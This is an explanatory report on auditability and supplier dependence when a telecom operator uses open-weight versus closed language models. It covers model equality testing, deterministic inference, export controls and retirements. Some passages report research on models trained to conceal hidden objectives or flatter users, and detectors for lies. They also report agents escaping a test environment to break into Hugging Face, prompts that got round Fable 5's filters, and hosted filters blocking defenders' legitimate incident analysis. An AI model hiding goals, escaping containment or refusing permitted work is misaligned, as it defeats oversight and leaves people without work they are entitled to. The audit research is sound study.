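The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, released OLMo 3 in November 2025 in two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion weights. It published the training text, the data for later tuning, the code, and copies of the models saved during training. About three quarters of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the main stage of training are web pages from Common Crawl, and most of the rest are scientific papers, code and mathematics. Ai2 removed duplicates and low-quality pages, then sorted the rest by topic and quality to choose how much of each to use.

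Ai2's tool OlmoTrace finds long stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and displays documents that contain them, usually within seconds. For example, if the assistant's answer gives ten seconds as the default for a base station timer, and OlmoTrace finds a matching 2019 forum post about an older base station, the engineer knows to check the current manual. The match doesn't prove that the model got the figure from that post, and the tool misses anything the model has paraphrased. It also covers only Ai2's data, so an operator that fine-tuned the model would have to index its own records too.

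The Swiss AI Initiative, in which the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich work with CSCS, released the first version of Apertus in September 2025 and version 1.5, which also handles images and audio, in July 2026. It publishes the weights under Apache 2.0, along with its data and code, but the July summary listed the code for preparing version 1.5's text as "soon to come".

The team filtered the text more strictly than the law required. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. The team listed the sites whose robots.txt blocked AI crawlers in January 2025 and deleted their pages from its data, including collections dating back to 2013. According to CSCS, this removed 8% of the English data and 4% of the non-English data. Version 1.5 uses the same list, so sites that opted out later may still be in its newer data. The team also used software to remove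 personal details and toxic documents.

To limit memorisation, the training program skips about one token in 50 when it calculates the model's errors. The model never learns to predict those tokens from that passage, so it is unlikely to recite long stretches of it. An operator could use the same method when fine-tuning a model on fault records.

Because the datasets are named, outsiders can check the team's promises. According to the Swiss summary, the team excludes data under "share-alike" licences, which require users to publish adapted versions on the same terms. Yet the summary lists one speech collection as partly under such a licence and doesn't specify which part the team used. An operator's lawyers could ask about that, but Google's summary of Gemma 4 contains no details this specific for them to ask about.

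Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecom operator, is a strategic partner of the initiative. When Apertus came out, Swisscom (2025) announced that it was among the first to deploy the model, on its Swiss AI platform, where it hosts the model for other organisations. It also said it was supporting public access during a series of AI events. This deployment shows that a fully open model can be a commercial service, but not that the model can diagnose network faults.

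Fully open models are much weaker than the strongest models. Apertus's technical lead, Imanol Schlag, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". In the project's own tests of untuned models, the first 70-billion-weight Apertus scored about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, which was 14 months older. OLMo 3's larger model came close to Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3 on many tests, but both are far smaller than Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion weights.

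The gap is acceptable for some work. The Swiss canton of Ticino, for example, runs Apertus in-house to translate sensitive government documents, according to EPFL. The gap matters more in fault diagnosis, where even a small loss of accuracy adds hundreds of wrong proposals a day. The ability to trace an answer to its source helps only when an engineer takes the time to use it.

### Comparing models before buying

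Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that scores from hosted closed models are weak evidence. They are writing for scientists, but an operator that runs 1,000 old incidents through two models faces the same difficulties.

A hosted model can change between tests. Michaelov and colleagues cite a prime-number recognition test on which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's results varied by up to 60% between March and June 2023. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, showed that GPT-4 hadn't lost a skill. The first version of the test contained only primes, and GPT-4 had switched from nearly always answering yes to nearly always answering no. The change would still have misled a buyer who tested the model only once. OpenAI has since retired the GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test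 on them.

A closed product also surrounds its model with hidden instructions, filters and sometimes search, so a tester can't tell which part produced a good answer. This matters less to an operator buying the whole product than to a scientist, but it matters more if the operator plans to build its own retrieval and filters around the model.

An operator that has the weights can calculate the probability the model assigns to each possible cause of a fault, and can send a senior engineer the cases where the leading causes have similar probabilities. If a hosted service doesn't provide these probabilities, the operator can ask the model how sure it is, but the answer is more generated text and may not match them.

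Michaelov and colleagues argue that reported performance alone is not a good enough reason to choose a closed model, even if only closed models reach the highest scores. They add that researchers who lack the costly machines and skilled staff to run open-weight models can rent them cheaply from hosts. They accept closed models for tasks where someone can check each answer, and as proof that a task is possible. For example, if a closed model correctly diagnoses 85% of a set of redacted incidents, an operator can use that result to judge a model it could run itself.

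The case against closed models is weaker for a buyer than for a scientist. Michaelov and colleagues define a closed model as a hosted system, but a closed model can also be installed on the operator's own machines, where the problem of changing versions need not arise. The operator also only needs to establish whether a product works on faults in its own network, not explain why it works, and it can repeat the test every month.

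Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that open weights don't solve contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, and they recommend models with public training data where possible. An easier remedy is for an operator to test models on its own recent incidents, which are private and often later than the model's cut-off date. The operator has to keep those incidents out of any fine-tuning data, or it will contaminate its own test.

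## Auditability: what can be checked with and without the weights

Auditability is the degree to which someone other than the developer can establish what a model is, what it did and why. Operators tend to find out how auditable a model is after something goes wrong. Suppose the fault-diagnosis assistant reads a burst of alarms and proposes deleting an entry from a cell's neighbour list, which tells phones which cells they may switch to next. An engineer makes the change, and calls start dropping. An investigator would want to know which model wrote the proposal, what text it received and returned, whether it would write the same proposal again, and why it wrote it.

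Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that which of these questions an investigator can answer depends on their access. A "white-box" investigator has the model's weights and training data, and a "black-box" one sees only inputs and outputs. A company that uses a supplier's model, with its own logs and prompts but not the weights, has "grey-box" access, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider the most common. An operator that runs an open-weight model falls between white and grey, because it has the logs and weights but usually not the training data.

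### Which model it was

An operator using a hosted closed model has to rely on the version name and the developer's word to know which model it is using. Many developers sell dated versions so that customers can avoid automatic upgrades. Michaelov and colleagues list three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o from a six-month period in 2024 and warn that the default may change with each release. An operator can avoid these changes by requesting a dated version, but it can't inspect what the host runs.

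An operator that runs an open-weight model locally can identify the model's files by their hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single weight produces a different string. If the operator stores the hashes when it approves a model, and its software compares them each time it loads the files, an investigator can later show which weights were running on a given night. The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, and the serving software, which runs the model, need the same checks because both affect the answer.

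A fixed version name doesn't protect a customer from faults in the way the host runs the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how this happened in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer prompts. A routine change on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour 16% of requests went to the wrong servers.
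- From 25 August, a configuration error on some servers occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- In the same week, a code change exposed a bug that sometimes dropped the most probable next token.

If the assistant had used Sonnet 4 that August, and Anthropic had misrouted its prompts at the average rate, about 160 incidents a day would have gone to the wrong servers. Engineers reading 20,000 proposals a day would have had little chance of noticing, and the version name would not have changed. Misrouting was much rarer at cloud companies that offered the same model, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

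Anthropic's own tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to customers' conversations, so they had trouble examining the bad answers. The confidentiality an operator wants from its host therefore makes the host's faults harder to find. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in a status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. It had published the full explanation by 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

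The product around a model can change too. In April 2026, Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code, its coding agent, to three changes in its products, none of which affected customers who sent prompts directly to the model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, the first change, on 4 March, reduced the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, but users objected, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. An operator that builds its own assistant and chooses such settings is less exposed to these changes than one that buys a finished product.

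Running a model locally doesn't prevent faults like these. An operator can introduce one by updating its serving software, and has fewer specialists to track it down. But the operator decides when to update, can test both versions on past incidents first, and can return to the earlier software the same day.

### Testing a service from outside

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check whether a service runs the model it advertises. The auditor sends a set of prompts, several times each, to the service and to a reference copy of the model. Models normally choose each token partly at random, so even identical models give varying answers, and the test compares the two patterns of variation. It takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, counts the positions at which both have the same token, and averages the counts:

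distance = S<sub>RR</sub> + S<sub>TT</sub> − 2 · S<sub>RT</sub>

S<sub>RR</sub> is the average agreement between two answers from the reference, S<sub>TT</sub> between two from the tested service, and S<sub>RT</sub> between one from each. If both run the same model, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. If 50-token answers agree on average at 12 positions within the reference, 14 within the service and 11 across the two, the distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. To judge whether 4 is large, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 4 or more, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

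With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected a typical change, such as a switch to a heavily compressed copy of the weights, about 77% of the time. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, a milder and common form of compression.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies. Each service offered one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Eleven gave answers that differed from those produced by Meta's weights. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its version of the smallest model was about as far from Meta's as a different model would have been. Every service from Microsoft's Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. (Liang co-founded Together AI, which took no part in the study.) Only two of the nine companies had disclosed using techniques that alter answers. The samples date from the summer of 2024, so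 they don't show how these companies perform today. A service that differs from Meta's weights also isn't always worse, since the size of the difference predicted accuracy on a coding test only moderately well.

An operator that rents an open-weight model can use this test. It runs the published weights once on a machine it controls to produce reference answers, then compares them with its host's. An operator using a closed model can compare the service only with its own earlier answers, so the test can reveal a change but not whether the service was right to begin with. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial resellers of closed models, using the developers' own services as the reference, and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave different answers from OpenAI's. The paper also warns that a pass doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts the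 auditor sent.

The assistant's operator could run the test every day on 25 redacted old incidents. The test's 250 requests, at 15,000 tokens each, would add 3.75 million tokens a day, a little over 1% of the assistant's normal input. At the 5% threshold, an unchanged service would fail the test about once every three weeks, so the operator would need to repeat a failed test before complaining. The test would almost certainly have missed Anthropic's first fault, which would have affected only about two of the 250 answers (0.8%).

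Dehghantanha and Homayoun say investigators need "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an answer and the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. No standard for this exists yet. The signed statements used in confidential computing could supply part of this attestation, because they identify the software on the host's machine.

### What it received and wrote

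The operator can save everything it sends and receives, wherever the model runs, but it has to do so at the time of the request. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. The assembled prompt comes near the top because it is lost when the request ends unless someone has stored it. The documents used for retrieval last longer but change as people edit them, so the record needs to include the passages the model received. The weights and training data come last. They last longest and often best explain an incident, but they usually stay with the developer.

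An operator that runs an open-weight model locally can store all the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Developers of hosted closed models often return only a summary of that reasoning, and their customers can't save the host's hidden instructions or see what its filters removed. In the motorway case, the full reasoning might include the claim that the deleted neighbour had carried no traffic for a week, which would lead the investigator to a broken traffic counter.

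### Getting the same answer again

To get repeatable answers, a user can set the model's "temperature" to zero so that it always chooses the most probable token, but the answers still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to rounding.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again, but adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server saves time by processing several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chips divide up their sums. The number of other customers' requests can therefore change the rounding, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, that tiny difference can decide which one the model outputs.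 From then on, two answers to the same prompt can diverge completely.

The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the chips add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

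This makes the model slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after some tuning. Even with the tuned version, an operator that sized its machines for bursts of alarms would need about 60% more of them. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the research organisation LMSYS, builds on the method for SGLang, another program for running models. Microsoft's *LLM-42* proposes a different approach, partly because rewritten calculations slow down every request, including those that nobody will need to repeat.

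Downloading the weights is therefore not enough to reproduce an answer. The operator also has to run this kind of software in everyday service, before any incident, and keep the same type of chip. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or generation of chips alters answers, especially in models that reason at length, because an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought. Customers of hosted closed models don't control the software or the chips, and Michaelov and colleagues report that the big developers' services don't offer fully repeatable answers.

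Repeated runs can partly make up for this. The investigator could run the motorway prompt 100 times. If 95 answers recommend deleting the neighbour, something in the prompt or the model reliably leads to that recommendation. If only two do, the engineer happened to get a rare answer. The investigator can then remove one ticket or alarm and run the prompt another 100 times to see whether that item made the difference. This also works on a hosted model, as long as the developer still offers the version that wrote the proposal.

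### Why it gave that answer

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that outsiders who can only send prompts can't audit a model thoroughly. There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so testing can find faults but can't rule them out. Asking the model to explain its decisions doesn't help much, because models' explanations often don't match how they reached their decisions.

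An auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the answer, which makes finding prompts that cause failures much quicker. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to see whether abilities the developer tried to remove come back, and can look for concepts in the model's internal calculations. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model flatters its users' politics. If nothing inside the model distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, it probably doesn't treat them differently. Such results must be rare, since a model that has just read a user's opinions will normally represent them somewhere.

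Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results, none of which comes with the weights. They note that a developer can give auditors deep access without publishing anything, through a secure room or an interface that runs the auditors' programs on the weights but prevents copying. Developers have little incentive to do this unless the law requires it. After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A telecom operator investigating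 a faulty neighbour list probably could not expect more access than that.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends testing through an interface. It treats interface access as the minimum for any audit and points out that the tests show how the actual system behaves. Anyone can also repeat them easily. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access, so it is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues.

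*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of how access to a model affects an audit. Developers often tune a model with a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. The researchers taught a language model about supposed errors in reward models, partly through invented documents, then trained it to exploit some of them and to conceal that objective. The model also exploited errors it had only read about. Four teams who knew nothing about its training then looked for what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using manipulated prompts, searches of the training data and tools that identify concepts inside the model. The fourth could only send prompts and did not find the objective.

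The result supports Casper and colleagues, but only one team worked without the weights. It also doesn't show that weights alone are enough, because the successful teams had the training data too, which an operator gets only with a fully open model.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent to repeat the search more than 11,000 times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained away most of the versions' readiness to confess. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

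| Extra tool | Success rate | What the investigator has to control |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 35.5% | Ordinary messages |
| **Model continues many varied pieces of raw text** | 58.0% | The layout of the text the model receives |
| **Model writes the user's next message, many times** | 53.2% | The layout of the text the model receives |
| **Agent's helper writes the first words of many answers** | 51.6% | The start of the answer |
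| **Steering the model's internal calculations towards honesty** | 22.3% | The weights |

The best tools didn't use the model's internals. On the versions that were easiest to audit, the five tools that did use them raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On versions trained more thoroughly to hide their behaviour, those five tools made the agent slightly worse than if it had only chatted with the model. One of them detected signs of competitive programming inside a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent failed to work out what they meant. The agent was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might do better.

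Having the weights would still have helped investigators use the most successful tools. Hosted services usually accept only messages in a fixed chat layout, whereas anyone who runs the model can give it raw text or write the beginning of its answer. Investigators may benefit more from this freedom in prompting than from seeing the model's internals.

Goyal and colleagues found a clearer benefit from access to a model's internal calculations. They trained small detectors to recognise false answers that four open-weight models had been told to give, and scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a lie above an honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors trained on 3,000 examples without data from inside the model scored 0.90. Adding one layer of the model's internal calculations raised the score to 0.98, and detectors given that layer but only 100 examples scored 0.92. Further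 layers added almost nothing. On kinds of lie absent from their training data, even the best-equipped detectors averaged only 0.67.

Some audit questions can be answered without the weights. When Goyal and colleagues measured whether a simple model treated two groups differently, sending it more queries helped more than access to its internals. An operator that suspects the assistant attributes faults to one manufacturer's equipment too readily could likewise send it hundreds of matched incidents that differ only in the manufacturer's name.

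### Whether operators can use the weights

Few operators employ anyone who could search a model's internals. For the motorway incident, it is largely true that good logs, approvals and tests matter far more to them than weights, and all three work with a closed model. If the saved prompt contains a three-week-old copy of the neighbour list, the investigator has found a cause without examining the model. If the approval log shows that the engineer accepted the proposal eight seconds after opening it, the operator has found a second problem. Regular tests on old incidents would reveal whether a new model version makes this kind of mistake more often.

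These methods would not detect some causes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list of possible causes includes malicious instructions in a prompt and corrupted retrieval documents, which logs can expose, but also poisoned training data and backdoors (planted triggers). Logs might show that the model responded strangely to one odd string of characters, but determining whether someone had planted that response would require the weights, and preferably the training data.

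The operator can store a copy of the weights and the serving software with the evidence, and have a university or security firm do that work months later. A trillion weights take up about two terabytes at two bytes each. A closed model's developer may have retired the version by then, and would decide who could examine it. A closed model installed on site is somewhat better, because the operator can freeze the version and repeat the prompt, but the operator still needs the developer's consent to let an outside specialist examine the model's internals. Faults that other researchers have found in the published weights are also worth checking, although their findings may not apply to a copy that the operator has fine-tuned.

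### The record for each incident

The assistant's software should save the following when it produces each proposal, and add the last two rows when an engineer acts on it.

| | Hosted closed model | Local open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Version requested and version reported, host, region, request number, date and result of the last equality test | Hashes of the weights and tokeniser, version of the serving software, type and number of chips |
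| **Input** | Complete prompt, version of each retrieved document, time at which each piece of network data was current | The same |
| **Output** | Complete answer and any summary of the reasoning | Complete answer and reasoning, probabilities of the leading causes |
| **Settings** | Temperature, length limit, amount of reasoning | The same, plus the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices) and whether repeatable mode was on |
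| **Decision** | Who reviewed the proposal, when they opened and approved it, what they altered | The same |
| **Effect** | Command applied to the network, what happened next, any reversal | The same |

The decision and effect rows matter because the assistant only proposes commands. An engineer may have corrected or mistyped the proposal, and without a record of the command the engineer entered, the investigator could blame the model for a human error.

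To make tampering visible, the software can include a hash of the previous record in each new one, so that altering an old record breaks the chain. The operator should regularly send the latest hash to a separate system, because an administrator with full access could otherwise alter a record and rebuild the chain. The people who run the assistant should not be able to delete its records.

Privacy law limits how long the operator may keep complete prompts, and a deleted prompt cannot be rerun. If the operator redacts prompts, it should do so before they reach the model, so that the saved text is exactly what the model read. As soon as an outage begins, the operator should also stop deleting any records connected to it. Apart from the prompts, the record contains little about customers, so the operator can keep it longer, including for the six months that the EU would require if the assistant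 counted as high-risk.

To find gaps in its records before an outage, an operator could pick an old proposal at random each month and ask an engineer who had no part in it to determine, from the record alone, which model wrote it, what input the model received and whether the same prompt still produces the same advice.

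## Dependence on a supplier

An investigator can repeat an old proposal only while someone still offers the model version that wrote it, and the assistant itself needs that model every four seconds. An operator depends on a supplier if losing the supplier would stop the assistant before the operator could replace the model. To measure this, the operator has to know what could stop the assistant, how many days of warning it would get (W), and how many days it would need to bring a tested replacement into service (R):

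incidents handled without the assistant = 20,000 × (R − W)

If the warning period W is longer than the replacement time R, engineers don't have to diagnose any incidents without the assistant. Suppose the operator needs 70 days to choose, test and approve another model. With 60 days' warning, engineers would have to diagnose 200,000 incidents without the assistant, and with no warning, 1.4 million. If the operator already has an approved substitute that it can switch on within an hour, a sudden loss would affect only about 800 incidents. The operator has little influence over W, but it can shorten R by approving a substitute in advance.

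### Five ways to lose a model

| | What happens | Usual warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Withdrawal** | The developer or host stops offering the model, to everyone or to one customer | From none to the notice period in the contract |
| **Refusal** | The service runs, but its filters block certain prompts | None |
| **Retirement** | The developer switches off an old version on a planned date | Weeks or months |
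| **Price change** | The model works but costs more than the operator wants to pay | Until the current contract ends |
| **Legal prohibition** | A government forbids the developer to supply the model or the customer to use it | From none to several months |

A price change does the least harm because the operator can keep paying while it looks for an alternative. Terms can still change quickly. When Anthropic restored its Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026, subscribers on several plans could use it within their normal allowance for a week, then had to buy credits. If several hosts sell the same open-weight model, an operator can switch to a cheaper host and keep the model it has tested, whereas a customer of a closed model can usually avoid a price rise only by changing models.

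A legal prohibition can apply to a developer's customers as well as the developer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how, in February and March 2026, the US government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. Large American carriers sell services to the military, so a carrier that used Claude for its fault-diagnosis assistant could have had to choose between the model and its defence contracts.

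The California court called the government's record of its reasons "slim" and in August found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (HSF Kramer). A carrier planning its purchases had to follow two court cases with opposite results.

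### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has strong filters and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer filters and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

The following Friday, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm in Washington (10:21 pm in London). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models kept working.

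HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, while Anthropic describes the order as taking effect immediately. Even in 90 minutes, the fault-diagnosis assistant could handle only about 1,250 incidents.

The government was concerned that attackers could get around Fable 5's filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic tested weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it also says that the Commerce Department's own testing centre judged the filters to be extremely strong.

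The Commerce Department relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Its export regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown, another law firm, called both uses new in its analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had earlier tried to control model weights, but not models as such. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also advised companies that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department did not yet have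 that power.

If renting a model counts as an export, the US government can cut off a foreign operator by writing to the developer. The operator does not receive the letter and has no chance to argue its case beforehand.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which ended the harm Legion complained of but left open whether access to a hosted model is an export.

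American infrastructure companies regained access first. On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 of them, including federal agencies. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to security commitments by Anthropic, including early government access to powerful new models for testing.

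An assistant built only on Fable 5 would have been down for about 18 days, during which some 360,000 incidents would have come in. Few operators could have been affected that badly, because Fable 5 was only three days old and an operator that tests a model before using it would still have been running an older one that the order did not cover. The same order would do far more damage a year after a model's release.

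Buying the model through a cloud company would not have helped. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sold Fable 5, but the order covered the model wherever customers bought it, and Anthropic could not give a date for its return on those three services. A closed model on an air-gapped server would have kept running that evening, but a foreign operator's legal right to keep using it would have depended on the wording of the order and the model's licence.

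A future order could be worse for foreign customers. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so it can collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with such orders. If Anthropic can identify foreign users, it can cut them off and keep serving Americans, whose complaints the US government has more reason to heed. HSF Kramer questions whether businesses outside the United States should rely on American AI that they could lose through a sudden policy change. Mistral appeals to the same fear in its sales pitch for Large 4.

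### When the service refuses

After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's staff wanted to use language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading hosted models, but the services blocked their requests because the prompts were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish investigators from an attacker.

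The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on the company's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it sent none of the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". These positions are compatible because filters can make hosted services less useful to attackers while defenders keep a local model for emergencies.

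Hugging Face didn't name the hosted services or say how many requests they blocked, and as a business that shares models, it benefits when companies download them. But Anthropic's description of its filters makes the account easy to believe. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The filter it added to end the June dispute also flags harmless requests more often in ordinary coding and debugging.

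When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The assistant's software would have to detect the switch and record which model wrote the proposal. If filters caught one prompt in 200, this would affect 100 incidents on an ordinary day. During an attack on the network, when many prompts contain an intruder's commands, it could affect most of the important incidents.

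Developers offer some defenders a way around the filters. Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners for defensive work, and the telecom operators among them could send it logs that Fable 5 would block. But Anthropic chooses the partners, and in June access also depended on the US government. On 30 June, only American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners with the government.

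An operator can reduce the risk by applying early for such a programme and by sending old attack logs to its hosted model to see what the filters block. Developers also train many open-weight models to decline some requests, but the operator can fine-tune the model or switch to another, and no outside filter blocks its engineers' requests.

### Retirement and revalidation

Developers of hosted models retire old versions because each one occupies machines that newer models could use. Anthropic has promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI gave developers three months' notice before it removed GPT-4.5 from its API on 14 July 2025. Google retired a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2025, exactly a year after releasing it, on a date it had published in advance. In November 2025, Anthropic also promised to keep the weights of its publicly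 released models for as long as the company exists, but this gives customers no right to use the models after they are retired.

A regulated operator can't switch to a new model version just by changing the name in its software, because it has to be able to show that the assistant still works. Suppose it runs the new model on 1,000 past incidents with known causes, and two engineers each spend three minutes judging every proposal. That takes 100 hours. A new model often responds differently to the same instructions, so the engineers may have to rewrite the prompts and repeat the test twice, which would bring the total to 300 hours. If the model is right about 85% of the time, a test of this size measures its accuracy to within about two percentage points either way. At 20,000 diagnoses a day, two points are 400 diagnoses.

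The operator might then run both models side by side for a month to compare them on live faults, which adds 9.6 billion tokens to its bill. Its privacy staff must also read the new model's storage terms. Some of this work can overlap, but 70 days is a reasonable estimate for all of it. If the developer retires each version after a year, the operator spends about a fifth of each year validating the next one. If the developer gives only 60 days' notice, the operator has to start before the notice arrives to finish in time.

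An operator that runs a model locally can keep using it until a newer one is good enough to justify the cost of testing. If the local model is closed, the operator can do so only until the contract ends.

### What downloaded weights secure

Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that "once model weights are published, developers lose control". A developer that closes, changes its policy or receives a government order cannot remove a copy from an operator's disks. The Apache 2.0 licence is also perpetual and irrevocable, so a developer that uses it cannot withdraw permission from users who keep to its terms. American export rules generally do not cover technology that its owner has already published.

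These protections apply only to the version that the operator already has. Developers can publish the next version on different terms, or not publish it. In November 2026, Alibaba launched its flagship model Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba had also kept earlier Max models closed while publishing smaller ones, so the launch does not necessarily mean that it is retreating from open weights. But an operator relying on Alibaba's open models may not get its best ones.

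Opinions differ on how long open releases will last. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* advised companies in July to stop assuming that every new model from Alibaba, Zhipu or DeepSeek would have downloadable weights, and to have a backup provider. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that people have predicted a more closed Chinese system since January 2025, but the releases have continued.

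The end of open releases would affect an operator gradually. A model that diagnoses faults well today will do so equally well next year, and retrieval can cover newer equipment. The operator would fall behind competitors with newer models, but it would have years to find a replacement, so W in the formula would be much longer than R. An operator that loses a hosted model can have no time to find a replacement.

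Keeping a local model running also requires chips, and few companies make suitable ones. NVIDIA designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Governments can restrict the sale of these chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a US rule that requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. The rule took effect on 19 November and also covers transfers within the five countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

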